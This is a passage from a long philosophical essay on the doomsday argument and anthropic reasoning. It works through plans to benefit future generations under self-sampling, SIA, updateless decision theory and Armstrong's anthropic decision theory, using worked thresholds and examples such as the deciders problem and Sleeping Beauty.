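A future that is 1,000 times less likely can still matter as much if it contains 1,000 times as many people. Tomasik calls this the Pascalian response, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an enormous reward is worth betting on. The response doesn't dispute the doomsday argument, but cancels its effect on expected value. The threshold of about 1 for Plan A shows the same cancellation. This cancellation makes the future only as important as the present, whereas at the original threshold of 0.002 the future mattered about 500 times as much.

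Tomasik thinks that even this offset is incomplete. Our influence probably fades with time, so having 1,000 times as many people in the future does not let us do 1,000 times as much good. Perhaps an AI that preserved its goals could slow the fading, but it is far from clear that anybody will build one. For illustration, he supposes a 1% chance that our actions predictably affect the far future, which he considers unrealistically high. Work on the present would then be worth 100 times as much as work on the future. For Plan A, a 1% chance of success would raise the threshold from about 1 to about 100 with the update, and from 0.002 to 0.2 without it. This is therefore a separate reason for doubt, which applies whether or not one accepts self-sampling.

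Tomasik later realised that the penalty may be much smaller if there are many civilisations. With the uniform prior from the universal doomsday calculation, our civilisation has a 14.4% chance of growing, and the threshold for Plan A is only about 0.007. For a prior that makes most civilisations short-lived, he estimates that the odds against a future n times as large grow roughly as n^(3/4). Since the stakes grow as n, the future's importance grows as n^(1/4). If n is 10^28, which he treats as a plausible middle value, the far future is about ten million times as important as the present, before allowing for our fading influence.

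Doubt about self-sampling has a similar effect. Someone with a 10% credence that being early is no evidence should carry out Plan A if b exceeds about 0.02. They should expect Plan B to add about 100 billion people, and nearly all of that expected number comes from the possibility that self-sampling is wrong. So their decision depends mostly on how much credence they give the alternatives to self-sampling, and hardly at all on the exact size of the doomsday penalty.

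### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested building a similar penalty into the prior. Only a few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of X others, so a random person's chance of being in that position should be at most a small multiple of 1/X. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, calls this a leverage penalty.

He wants the leverage penalty to solve a problem he named Pascal's mugging. A stranger says he controls simulated worlds and will save 10^(10^100) lives if you give him five dollars. Simpler hypotheses usually get higher priors, but this number is simple to describe, so a penalty for complexity does not lower the probability nearly enough to make the offer worthless. A leverage penalty does, because it reduces the probability in proportion to the number of lives.

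However, the penalty can prevent evidence from changing your mind. If the stranger opened a burning portal in the sky, you still could not believe him, because no experience a human can have is strong enough to overcome a prior that low. You would also have to reject a well-confirmed theory of dark energy if it implied that our descendants could support that many people, since we could prevent all those people from existing by destroying ourselves.

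Yudkowsky thinks that more realistic numbers cause no such trouble. If the galaxies we can reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, the prior probability that the 100 billion humans so far would be responsible for all of it is about 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and your eyes send your brain about a million bits per second. Looking around the room provides enough evidence, because hardly anyone in such a future would see what you see. Being one of, say, the 10,000 people who contribute most to saving the future adds little improbability by comparison.

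This shows that you can become sure you are early if the future is large. But early people in Small see the same room, so looking around does not help you tell whether you are in Small or Large. If each world's prior probability is divided equally among its people, each early person gets 1,000 times as much in Small as in Large. Ruling out the later people then leaves odds of 1,000 to 1 against Large, which is the doomsday argument again. Yudkowsky suggests interpreting the penalty roughly this way, with each universe's share of reality divided among everything in it, and worries about what it might imply for anthropic problems.

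The penalty also makes the size of the promise irrelevant. If the portal is a billion times more likely to appear when the stranger is honest, paying him saves a billion lives in expectation, whether he promised 10^(10^100) or far more. Similarly, the expected number of extra people under Plan B stayed near 1.25 billion in the table. Yudkowsky is uneasy about paying someone you are almost certain is lying, and says he would instead question whether his original prior was reasonable. He knows of no better candidate for a prior than one combining a leverage penalty with a complexity penalty, but considers the problem unsolved.

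### Is it suspicious that we seem so important?

Being able to decide whether a large future happens is rare in a different way from just living before it. Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* treats our apparent importance as evidence. You are important in this sense if you could take an action that would make a large expected difference to the value of history, for better or worse, even if you never take it.

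Mogensen supposes that 10 billion people live through a dangerous period in which humanity could destroy itself, and that they are the most important people who will ever live. If humanity does not survive the period, 100 billion people will ever have lived, as in Small, and one in ten will have been important. If it does survive, the total will be 100 trillion, as in Large, and only one in 10,000 will have been important. Under self-sampling, being important is therefore 1,000 times as likely in the shorter history, so someone who was 95% confident of the longer one should lower that confidence to about 1.9%.

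Under self-sampling, updating on being early lowers the odds of Large. Learning that you are also important does not change the odds further, because one early person in ten is important in both worlds.

Mogensen also claims that SIA cancels the original doomsday argument but not the new one. You know that you are "here now", in a place and time that exactly one person occupies in each history. Under self-sampling, this counts against the longer history by 1,000 to 1, which cancels the extra weight that SIA gives it. Being here now also implies that you are early, so your birth rank adds nothing, which is why he rejects the original argument. But it does not imply that you are important, so he thinks your importance still counts against the longer history.

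This does not follow, at least with his numbers. Evidence can be redundant even if what you already know does not imply it. If you know that you are one of the 100 billion people who exist in both histories, you have a one-in-ten chance of being important in each, so learning that you are important favours neither history. SIA gives the same answer directly, because both histories contain 10 billion important people. If you learned of your importance first, your location would be redundant too, because all the important people exist in both histories, whereas Mogensen says that SIA would then cancel the evidence from your importance and your location would count against the longer history.

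Someone who relies on self-sampling without SIA still has to decide what to give up in response to the argument. They could suppose that extinction risk will stay at 15% per century, which would make every generation important. But humanity would then have a better than 50% chance of dying out within 450 years, and a 99% chance within 3,000. Mogensen leans towards another answer, that we have almost no power over the long-term future. Having so little importance would be quite ordinary even if humanity survived. This answer makes Large easier to believe in, but it doesn't help Plan B, which assumes that the early people can raise Large's probability by a whole percentage point. Mogensen is unsure whether reducing extinction risk would remain a priority.

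### Are we at the hinge of history?

Even if we can influence the future, later people may be able to do so more effectively. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, measures how influential a time is by the good one can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. By this measure, a hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of history was not influential, because they had no way of knowing how. MacAskill concludes that ours is quite unlikely to be the most influential time ever, so people who care equally about everyone should generally invest their resources for later use. At 5% interest, an investment grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and later people may also understand better what to do with it.

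According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, one of MacAskill's two main arguments concerns base rates. The general idea is that if history has a great many periods, a given one is unlikely to be the most influential unless we have strong evidence that it is special. If humanity lasts 10,000 centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for ours is one in 10,000. Evidence that favours our century by 100 to 1 would raise this to only about 1%. This reasoning concerns only our place within a large future and, unlike the doomsday argument, does not make such a future less probable.

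However, the equal prior is open to question. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* reports that MacAskill mentions in a footnote that other priors would favour the hinge claim more, and that extinction or a permanent lock-in of values would reduce the number of future people who could be more influential. Earlier people can also affect later ones, but not the other way round. Suppose that from some century onwards, each century has a 1% chance of an event that settles the rest of history. The first of those centuries has a 1% chance of being decisive, while the ten-thousandth has practically none, because an earlier event would almost certainly have settled history already. With this prior, evidence of 100 to 1 that the first century is decisive would raise that chance to about 50%. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticises both of MacAskill's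 main arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous.

The early people could follow MacAskill's advice to invest by postponing Plan A and letting their savings grow, provided that humanity survives long enough for someone to spend them. Postponing Plan B would defeat its purpose if the danger it guards against arrived before the savings were spent.

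## How updateless decision theory evaluates the same plan

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses between policies, which are rules that give an action for each observation the agent might make. Before updating on its evidence, it finds the policy with the best expected results under the prior probabilities of the worlds. It then takes the action that policy gives for what it actually observes. In most everyday decisions, this leads to the same action as updating first and then choosing. The two methods can differ when several people have to make the same choice, even if everyone knows how many people there are.

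### The deciders problem

The forum post *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates a puzzle by a user called Psy-kosh. Ten people who all want to help children in Africa go into separate rooms, and somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, nine of them, picked at random, become deciders. If it lands heads, only one does. They each learn whether they are a decider, but not how many others there are. Each decider then answers "yea" or "nay", and the answers determine a donation to charity:

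| Answers | Tails (nine deciders) | Heads (one decider) |
|---|---|---|
| All yea | $1,000 | $100 |
| All nay | $700 | $700 |
| Mixed | nothing | cannot happen |

Suppose the ten people agree on an answer before the toss. Yea is worth 1/2 × $1,000 + 1/2 × $100 = $550, and nay is worth $700, so they should agree on nay.

Now you learn that you are a decider. This had a 90% chance if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads, so you should be 90% sure of tails. If the other deciders will answer as you do, answering "yea" now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than $700. Every decider can reason the same way, so they would all break an agreement they had good reason to make, although their aims have not changed.

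The 90% probability of tails is correct. If the group played 100 times and the coin landed tails in half the games, there would be 450 deciders in the tails games and 50 in the heads games, so nine out of ten deciders would be right to believe the coin landed tails. But always answering yea would raise an average of $550 per game, less than the $700 raised by always answering nay. The $910 is an average over deciders, so it counts each $1,000 donation nine times, once for each person who took part in the decision.

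One reader of the post corrects this by crediting each of the nine deciders with a ninth of the donation. Yea is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 to a decider, and nay is worth $140. These are the original $550 and $700 divided by five, the average number of deciders. Another reader notices that if all ten people guess the coin from whether they are deciders, nine will be right. When the coin lands heads, the one who is wrong is the only decider.

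A single decider cannot improve the result by switching. If everyone else plans to answer yea, yea is worth $910 to you and nay only $70, because a mixed answer loses the whole donation. If everyone else plans to answer nay, nay is worth $700 and yea only $10. Both agreements are stable, but agreeing on nay raises $150 more per game on average.

Updating would give the right answer if every decider controlled a separate donation. A group that always answered yea would then raise an average of $4,550 per game, compared with $3,500 for nay, so yea would be the better choice both for a group agreeing in advance and for a decider who had updated. In the original game, a decider who updates goes wrong by counting one shared donation as if each decider had caused all of it.

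*SUDT*, a post that sets out a simplified version of UDT, gives a higher-stakes example. A coin has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it does, a powerful being called Omega asks a million people to choose between H and T, and humanity survives only if they all choose H. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks one of them at random, and humanity survives only if that person chooses T. Anyone who hears the question should be about 99.9% sure of heads, since they were a million times as likely to hear it in that case. But humanity has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving if everyone acts on this and chooses H, compared with a 999 in 1,000 chance if everyone chooses T.

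### The formula

UDT gives the value of a policy π as a sum over all possible worlds w:

Value of π = sum of P(w) × U(w, π)

P(w) is the prior probability of world w, and U(w, π) is the value of that world's entire history if everyone in it who follows policy π acts on it. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value. If it then observes x, it takes π(x), the action the policy gives for x. In the deciders problem, this calculation gives $700 for "answer nay if you are a decider" and $550 for "answer yea if you are a decider", without producing the $910 figure.

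Wei Dai proposed the first version of updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI that knows its own source code. Each possible world is a program that may run the agent's algorithm as one of its parts. If the algorithm answers a given input with Y instead of Z, every program that runs it on that input receives Y. The answer also affects programs that contain a different algorithm, if the two algorithms necessarily give the same outputs for the same inputs. To evaluate an answer, the agent works out what would happen in all of these programs.

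This gives a reason to treat the early people's choices as linked. If they reason in the same way from the same information, they must all reach the same conclusion. The theory does not establish how far real people meet this condition. Wei Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" that estimates what follows from its choices, and he describes how to handle such mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. Another open problem is how to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

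Plan A does not rely much on this link if its benefits are proportional to the number of people who take part. Large has 999 later people for each early person, so each person who gives up 1 unit would produce 999b units there. Someone who decided only for themselves would face the same tradeoff as someone who decided for all 100 billion. The link matters much more if a plan fails unless everyone takes part, as the donation fails when the deciders disagree.

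### Choosing one answer or a whole policy

In the 2009 version, now called UDT1, the agent receives an observation and looks for the best answer to that observation. Wei Dai (2010), in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, changed this so that the agent first chooses a policy for all possible observations and then looks up its answer. This version is UDT1.1. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the two rules side by side. In simplified notation, they are:

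UDT1: value of answering y to x = sum over E of M(x, y, E) × U(E)

UDT1.1: value of policy f = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is a list of complete histories, one for each world the agent cares about, and U(E) is the value of the whole list. M, the mathematical intuition, gives the probability that the worlds would turn out as E describes if the agent answered x with y (in UDT1) or followed the entire policy f (in UDT1.1). The prior does not appear separately because it is part of U. If what happens in one world makes no difference to how much the agent cares about another, U(E) is the sum of the values of the histories, each multiplied by its world's prior. The rule for UDT1.1 then becomes the formula above.

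The case that led to the change involves two identical agents with the same aims who receive different inputs, say the numbers 1 and 2, and do well only if they give different answers. An agent that sees a 1 and considers only its answer to 1 has no obvious way of working out what its twin will do with a 2. If it reasons that its twin is just like itself, it may even conclude that the two answers will always match. Under UDT1.1, both agents compare the same four policies:

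- Answer A to either number.
- Answer A to 1 and B to 2.
- Answer B to 1 and A to 2.
- Answer B to either number.

The second and third do equally well, but identical agents will break the tie in the same way, so both follow the same policy and give different answers. UDT1 could also succeed if its mathematical intuition happened to contain the right expectation about the twin, but the theory does not guarantee this.

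A variant of Plan A has the same structure. In it, the early people know whether their birth rank is odd or even, and the plan works only if both groups pay. With b at 0.01 and a 50% chance of Large, the plan is worth about 400 billion units if both groups pay, loses 50 billion if only one does, and is worth nothing if neither does. A person with an odd rank who follows UDT1 and expects the even group to refuse will also refuse. Under UDT1.1, people compare all four combinations of the groups' choices and choose the one in which everyone pays. In the original Plan A, all the early people make the same relevant observation, so they have only one choice to make, and UDT1 and UDT1.1 agree.

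### Plan A at the original threshold

Only the early people have a decision to make, so we need to compare just two policies. We assume that they care about the total welfare of everyone, and the prior of each world is again one half. In billions of units, the results are:

| If you are early | Small | Large | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay | −100 | −100 + 99,900b | −100 + 49,950b |

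Paying is better if b exceeds 100/49,950, or about 0.002. The updating agents who accepted self-sampling required b to exceed about 1.002, so they turned down an offer of half a unit for each later person. Under UDT, the early people accept that offer. If history ran many times with even odds of Small and Large, their policy would cost 100 billion units per run and return an average of 24,975 billion.

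Each early person uses the knowledge that they are early to determine which line of the policy to follow. This knowledge does not change the weight of either world, because both contain early people who will follow that line. The formula assigns a weight to each world as a whole, so Large keeps its full weight even though 99,900 billion of its people are not early, and it would not gain weight if more of them were.

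Dividing credit among the deciders fixed the problem with updating in the deciders problem, but it does not help a self-sampler here. In that problem, the number of deciders depended on the coin, so when there were nine, each could take credit for a ninth of the donation. Here, the same number of early people decide in Small and in Large, so dividing the credit leaves the odds at 1,000 to 1 against Large. Those odds come from the later people, who make no decision about Plan A.

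Someone who updates using the self-indication assumption (SIA) also gets a threshold of 0.002 for Plan A, because SIA returns the credence in Large to one half. The threshold therefore does not require UDT to be correct, but UDT gives the same threshold regardless of whether a person's existence is evidence for a larger population.

The size of the future again has its full effect, so the threshold keeps falling as Large grows. Anyone who finds this excessive could give such enormous futures a much lower prior in the formula. With a prior of 1/1001 for the original Large, the threshold under UDT would be 1.002, the same as for the self-samplers.

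### Plan B and the full percentage point

Plan B raises the chance of Large from 10% to 11%, so we have to say what the prior is when the probabilities themselves depend on the policy. A reader of *SUDT* raises a similar question about a coin that somebody tosses only after the agent has acted. One solution is to describe each world by what would happen in it under each policy:

| Case | Prior | Without the plan | With the plan |
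|---|---|---|---|
| Large either way | 10% | Large | Large |
| Large only with the plan | 1% | Small | Large |
| Small either way | 89% | Small | Small |

The plan makes a difference only in the second case. Because that case still has its full 1% probability, the plan is again worth about ten lives per early person, whereas the updating agents would give up only an eightieth of a life for it.

Early people who followed causal decision theory and updated by self-sampling had trouble deciding, because the probability of the second case depended on what they expected to do. Under UDT, the second case has a weight of 1% whatever they expect to do, so deciding in favour of the plan does not make it less attractive.

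The same goes for Bostrom's Adam, who hoped to make a wounded deer appear by resolving to have a child unless one did. The prior chance of a deer is one in 10,000 whatever policy he adopts, so his resolution will almost certainly lead to a child and no deer, and he should hunt if he wants to eat. A government that resolves to found colonies whenever a gamma-ray burst occurs should likewise plan for a 90% chance of a burst, if that is the ordinary estimate.

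Practical doubts about a plan, such as Tomasik's worry that our influence fades with time, still matter. They concern what the plan would achieve in each world, so they change the values in the formula.

### Why ordinary evidence still counts

An agent that never updates might seem bound to ignore everything it learns. To see why it does not, suppose that the early people can survey the sky for dangerous asteroids before deciding on Plan A. The survey gives a favourable result 90% of the time in Large and 20% of the time in Small. They can now choose between four policies. With b at 0.0015, which was too little without the survey, the values in billions of units are:

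| Policy | Small | Large | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −100 | 49.9 | −25.1 |
| Pay only after a favourable result | −20 | 44.9 | 12.4 |
| Pay only after an unfavourable result | −80 | 5.0 | −37.5 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to pay only after a favourable result, and Bayes' rule leads to the same choice. A favourable result raises the probability of Large from 50% to about 82% and lowers the minimum b to about 0.0012. An unfavourable result lowers the probability to about 11% and raises the minimum b to about 0.009.

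They agree because the plan's line for a favourable survey result takes effect only in histories where the early people see one. Such histories have a weight of 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.45 in Large and 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.10 in Small, which is the same 9 to 2 ratio that Bayes' rule gives. The line for "I am early" takes effect in every history of both worlds, so its weights remain equal. If some possible histories had no early people, this line would also take effect in only some histories, as the line for a favourable result does.

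Wei Dai makes a similar point with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and its score rewards accurate probabilities. A policy gives an answer for every possible sequence of earlier draws. Its answer for "two reds so far" affects the score only when the first two balls are red, which happens in two ninths of cases. Three of the eight remaining balls are then red, so the best answer is 3/8. The agent ends up with the usual answers without revising any probabilities, because it ignores the worlds that each answer cannot affect.

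An agent's choice can sometimes affect a world that its observation has ruled out. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it thinks the agent would have paid after heads. In Wei Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. A policy of paying leaves it with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. So a UDT agent pays even after seeing heads, when it knows the payment will bring it nothing.

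Plan A is less strange than paying the predictor, because the early people have not ruled out Large, and if they live in it, their own payments produce the benefit. Someone who would refuse to pay the predictor can therefore still accept 0.002 as the threshold for Plan A, although they may need another reason for it, such as SIA.

### A hundred copies who also pay

In the version of Large with simulations, each early person has 100 simulated copies. If the copies have the same information as the original and reason in the same way, they follow the same line of the policy. Suppose that each copy also loses 1 unit by paying, that the copies' payments benefit no one, and that only the 99,900 billion ordinary later people receive b.

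Small still has 100 billion people who pay, but Large now has 10,100 billion. The expected cost therefore rises from 100 billion units to 5,100 billion, while the expected benefit stays at 49,950 billion × b. Paying is worthwhile if b exceeds 5,100/49,950, or about 0.102.

We can reach the same figure from one person's point of view. If you give equal weight to each person like us, you are about 98% likely to be a copy and about 1% likely to be in Small, and in either case your payment achieves nothing. The remaining possibility, with probability 1/102, is that you are an original in Large and your payment produces 999b units. The expected benefit is therefore 999b/102 units, which exceeds the 1 unit you pay if b is more than about 0.102.

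So if b is 0.2, you should make the sacrifice even though you are about 98% sure that you live in a simulation and that it will help nobody. It would be better if only the originals made the sacrifice, but no policy can achieve this while originals and copies observe the same thing. If the copies could see a sign that the originals could not, the best policy would be to make the sacrifice unless you see the sign, and the threshold would return to 0.002.

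The copies raise the threshold because their welfare counts. If they felt nothing, the threshold would be 0.002 again, however many there were. If they do feel the loss, the threshold with n copies of each early person is (n + 2)/999. With 10,000 copies, this is about 10, so a plan that gave each later person 5 units would do more harm than good, even though Large would still have a prior of one half.

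Adding the copies also brings UDT closer to self-sampling. An agent that samples itself from everyone in both worlds now gives Large a probability of about 8.4% instead of 0.1%. If the agent counts the losses to all the copies, its threshold for Plan A falls from 1.002 to about 0.112 because Large is more probable. Under UDT, the threshold rises from 0.002 to about 0.102 because the plan's total losses are greater. At 100 copies per person, the two methods would disagree only about plans with b between 0.102 and 0.112.

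The copies make Plan B less attractive as well. The plan now adds 1,099 billion lives in expectation, counting the copies' own. But the expected number of people who make sacrifices for it rises from 100 billion to 1,200 billion, because there is an 11% chance of a world with 10,000 billion copies. The most that each of them should give up falls from about ten lives' worth of welfare to just over 0.9.

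### Probabilities become values

Wei Dai has remarked that UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical ones. An early person who updates has to estimate the probability that they live in Large. Under UDT, they can decide without that probability, using only the prior of each world and a way of valuing everything that happens in it, including what happens to people in other positions.

He illustrates this with Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher, who is sure, before any test, that the theory with a trillion times as many observers is true. Suppose the test costs each philosopher a dollar. Anyone who skips it and relies on the larger theory will cause one death if the smaller theory is true. The theories have equal priors, but if the larger one is true, a trillion times as many philosophers face the choice. A policy of skipping the test therefore saves a trillion dollars in the larger universe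 for each death it causes in the smaller one.

If you add up benefits across people and think a trillion dollars is worth more than one life, you skip the test, as though you agreed with the philosopher that the larger theory was almost certain. If you think that no number of one-dollar savings can justify a death, you run the test. You can make either choice while giving each theory a probability of one half, so the dispute is now about whether many small benefits can outweigh a great harm.

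A simple bet shows how values can determine the fair odds, as a probability usually does. In the example of the two rooms, the probability that a girl's neighbour is also a girl was 1/3 or 1/2, depending on which evidence she used. Suppose every girl bets separately that her neighbour is a girl, and we add up the winnings. The world with two girls contains two bets, and each of the two worlds with one girl contains one. All three worlds have the same prior, so half the expected bets win, and even odds are fair. If there is one joint bet for each world instead, only a third of the expected bets win. A reader of the post about the deciders suggests the same distinction between choices that pay off separately and choices that pay off together. Under UDT, we do not have to decide which number is the girl's real credence, as long as we know what each bet pays and to whom.

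Under UDT, an agent with certain values can still act as if it had updated. A reader of *SUDT* imagines someone who assigns the same fixed value to every outcome in a world they know they do not live in. After seeing heads in the counterfactual mugging, this person refuses to pay, just as they would if they had updated. The post's author replies that UDT takes a person's values as given, so it does not count this choice as a mistake. But he doubts that updating is always equivalent to a change of values. When your decision determines whether you will exist, the changed values must include a value for outcomes in which you do not exist, and ordinary updating has nothing that corresponds to it.

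None of this settles what the early people should believe. In an example from *SUDT*, Omega makes a million copies of you and flips a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, all the copies go in green rooms. If it lands tails, one goes in a green room and the rest go in red ones. The copies in green rooms must then guess how the coin landed, and humanity survives only if they guess correctly. A copy in a green room may be right to believe, with about 99.9% confidence, that the coin landed heads, but the best policy is still to choose tails. Similarly, an early person could accept the doomsday argument as an account of what to believe and still pay for Plan A. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, by contrast, defends using such credences in decisions, on the ground that self-sampling and SIA are independently justified.

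The threshold of 0.002 depends on the early people adding up everyone's welfare. If they cared about average welfare, or only about their own, they could set a different threshold even with the same prior and the same beliefs about what the plan would do.

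## How the verdict depends on whose welfare counts

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) applies the updateless approach to people who do not know which observer they are. His anthropic decision theory (ADT) addresses what they should do but not what they should believe. The right choice depends on whether they add up everyone's welfare, average it, or care only about their own. In the comments on his post *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong agrees with a reader that ADT is a fragment of UDT. He presented it separately because philosophers who study anthropic problems can accept its assumptions without accepting all of UDT.

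### Sleeping Beauty buys a coupon

Armstrong develops the theory using the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin, and wake her on Monday without telling her the day. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday, then wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed tails? Self-sampling gives 1/2, because she was certain to wake up either way. SIA gives 2/3, because two of the three awakenings she might be having follow tails.

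If the researchers ran the experiment 100 times, about 50 tosses would land tails, but about 100 of the 150 awakenings would follow tails. So long-run frequencies support a probability of 1/2 for tails if we count experiments and 2/3 if we count awakenings. Armstrong concludes that probability is unsuitable here, and asks about a bet instead.

Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell the awakenings apart, so she will make the same choice every time. If the price is x pounds, buying has these results:

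| Beauty's values | Heads | Tails | Highest price she should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up welfare over awakenings | −x | 2 − 2x | £2/3 |
| Averages welfare over awakenings | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

Both rows give heads and tails a probability of one half. At a price of 60 pence, buying gains 10 pence per experiment on average if Beauty adds the results of her awakenings, and loses 10 pence if she averages them. A total utilitarian therefore bets as if she held SIA, and an average utilitarian bets as if she held SSA. Someone who gives all her winnings to a cause will also pay up to £2/3, since the cause collects twice after tails.

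We cannot infer Beauty's credence from the price alone. If she thinks tails has a probability of 1/2 and counts the profit from both purchases, she also pays up to £2/3. If she counts both but thinks the probability is 2/3, she pays up to 80 pence, and at 75 pence she loses an average of 12.5 pence per experiment. She has counted the second awakening twice, once in her credence and once in her winnings, like the updating deciders who expected $910 from answering yea.

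### The assumptions behind ADT

To get from the table to advice for Beauty when she wakes, Armstrong needs up to three assumptions, depending on the case:

- Anthropic diachronic consistency: an agent can commit to a future decision, unless her later self has forgotten the commitment or wants something different.
- Irrelevant outside details: if two problems offer identical agents the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide the same way however the problems came about.
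- Irrelevant inside details: if two situations have the same setup, allow the same combinations of choices, and give each agent the same utility for each combination, the agents should decide the same way in both.

The assumption about consistency is enough to solve the original puzzle when Beauty is a total or average utilitarian, because she can work out the best policy on Sunday and commit to it. In another version, a machine creates one Beauty after heads and two after tails, so nobody exists on Sunday to make a commitment. For this version, Armstrong uses the assumption about outside details. He motivates it by imagining that Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday and can pay to have her memories back while she decides. She has no reason to pay, because knowing how she got there would not help her choose.

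He needs the assumption about inside details for selfish agents, because their copies want different things and so cannot rely on a shared commitment. This assumption is the easiest of the three to doubt. A causal decision theorist can object that one copy's choice has no effect on the other's, so the agents should not reason as though the choices were linked.

Armstrong uses the term "linking" for any restriction on the combinations of choices that agents can make. If identical agents both believe "We will both choose the same," they reason alike and make it true, so the linking is self-confirming for them. "We will choose differently" is not self-confirming, because identical agents who believed it would still choose alike. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would also accept it, then maximizes expected utility given that linking, using the ordinary probabilities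 of the worlds.

Agents can expect to choose alike without being identical. Suppose each of the two Beauties has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at an extra 5 pence. They can still rely on choosing alike if the price is below £2/3 or exceeds it by more than 5 pence, but not in between. This gives the early people some reason to treat their choices as linked despite their differences. But when people disagree about how to share the gains from cooperating, the choice becomes a negotiation, and Armstrong says ADT is incomplete without an agreed method of sharing.

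### Plan A for an average utilitarian

Plan A takes 1 unit from each early person and, in Large, gives b units to each later person. Averaging changes the result because Large has 1,000 times as many people to divide by:

| If the early people pay | Small | Large | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, in billions | −100 | −100 + 99,900b | −100 + 49,950b |
| Average welfare | −1 | −0.001 + 0.999b | −0.5005 + 0.4995b |

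A total utilitarian pays if b exceeds about 0.002, as before. An average utilitarian pays only if b exceeds 0.5005/0.4995, or about 1.002. A total utilitarian who has updated by self-sampling has exactly the same threshold, although the average utilitarian still gives Large a probability of one half.

The thresholds match because both calculations divide by each world's population. After learning that they are early, a self-sampler divides each world's prior probability by its population and multiplies the result by the change in total welfare. An average utilitarian keeps the prior unchanged and divides the change in total welfare by the population instead. The worlds therefore have the same relative weights in both calculations.

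Someone who updates by self-sampling and also averages divides by the population twice. Small then has 1,000 times the probability of Large, and each unit lost in Small already counts 1,000 times as much as a unit gained in Large. The threshold rises to about 1,001:

| How the early people treat being early | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| Update by SIA | 0.002 | 1.002 |
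| Update by self-sampling | 1.002 | 1,001 |

When b is 100, the plan would raise expected average welfare by about 49 units under the prior, yet average utilitarians who update by self-sampling would reject it. They might sincerely hold both views, but they would be discounting the future twice. Anyone who already gives the future little weight because they care about the average needs a further reason to lower its probability.

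### Who belongs in the average?

Self-sampling gives different answers for different reference classes, and Armstrong finds a close parallel in average utilitarianism. Suppose Beauty averages welfare over other people as well as herself, and the bet does not affect them. She pays up to 50 pence for the coupon if nobody else exists, 57 pence if there is one other person, and 65 pence if there are ten. As the number of other people grows, her price approaches £2/3, the price for a total utilitarian, because her own awakenings hardly change the number she divides by.

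Plan A works the same way. If both worlds also contain the 100 million billion aliens who weakened the doomsday argument, and the average includes them, the threshold falls from 1.002 to about 0.002. So average utilitarians who agree about everything on Earth could disagree about Plan A because they disagree about whether aliens exist.

But the parallel is not exact. When the reference class included only one later person in a hundred, the self-samplers' threshold was about 0.012. If the average includes only one later person in a hundred, the threshold without updating is about 1.2. The thresholds differ because leaving people out of a reference class affects only the probabilities, while leaving them out of an average also means ignoring what the plan does for them.

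In a discussion of Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), Wei Dai raised another problem about whom to include in the average. Someone tosses a coin, tells 99 out of 100 people how it landed, and tells the other one the opposite. If you hear "heads", a ticket that pays $1 on heads should be worth up to 99 cents to you, and it is if you average welfare over all 100 people. But if you average only over the people who heard "heads", you should pay no more than 50 cents, because the 99 people who gain after heads together count no more than the one who loses after tails. Averaging only over people with the same evidence as you can make you ignore very good evidence.

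Another reader of the post noticed that the verdict also depends on whether people share a world. Suppose that after tails, a second toss decides which of the two Beauties to create, so they never exist together. To keep the probabilities equal, a second toss after heads decides whether to create the one Beauty or nobody. There are now three equally likely worlds with one Beauty each, two of them after tails, so an average utilitarian pays up to £2/3 instead of £1/2. Armstrong responded by narrowing his assumption about inside details to cases with the same possible worlds and the same number of people in each.

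Averaging also gives great weight to possibilities with hardly anyone in them, which caused trouble for self-sampling in the case of solipsism. Suppose you assign a prior of one in a billion to being the only person who ever lives, divide the remaining probability evenly between Small and Large, and can give up 1 unit of welfare to give somebody else 100. If you decide only for yourself, under averaging you should keep your unit. Your loss would lower the average by a whole unit if you were alone, while in Small the gift would raise it by only about a billionth. The gift would be justified only if the other person gained about 200 units. Linked decisions help because if 100 billion people in Small all make such gifts, the average rises by 99 units, and the remote chance of being alone hardly matters.

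### Plan B and the quality of later lives

For a total utilitarian, extra people with good lives make the world better even if they are no happier than we are, while an average utilitarian values them only if they raise the average. If an early person has welfare e and a later person has welfare l, the average is e in Small and 0.001e + 0.999l in Large, so going from Small to Large changes the average by 0.999(l − e).

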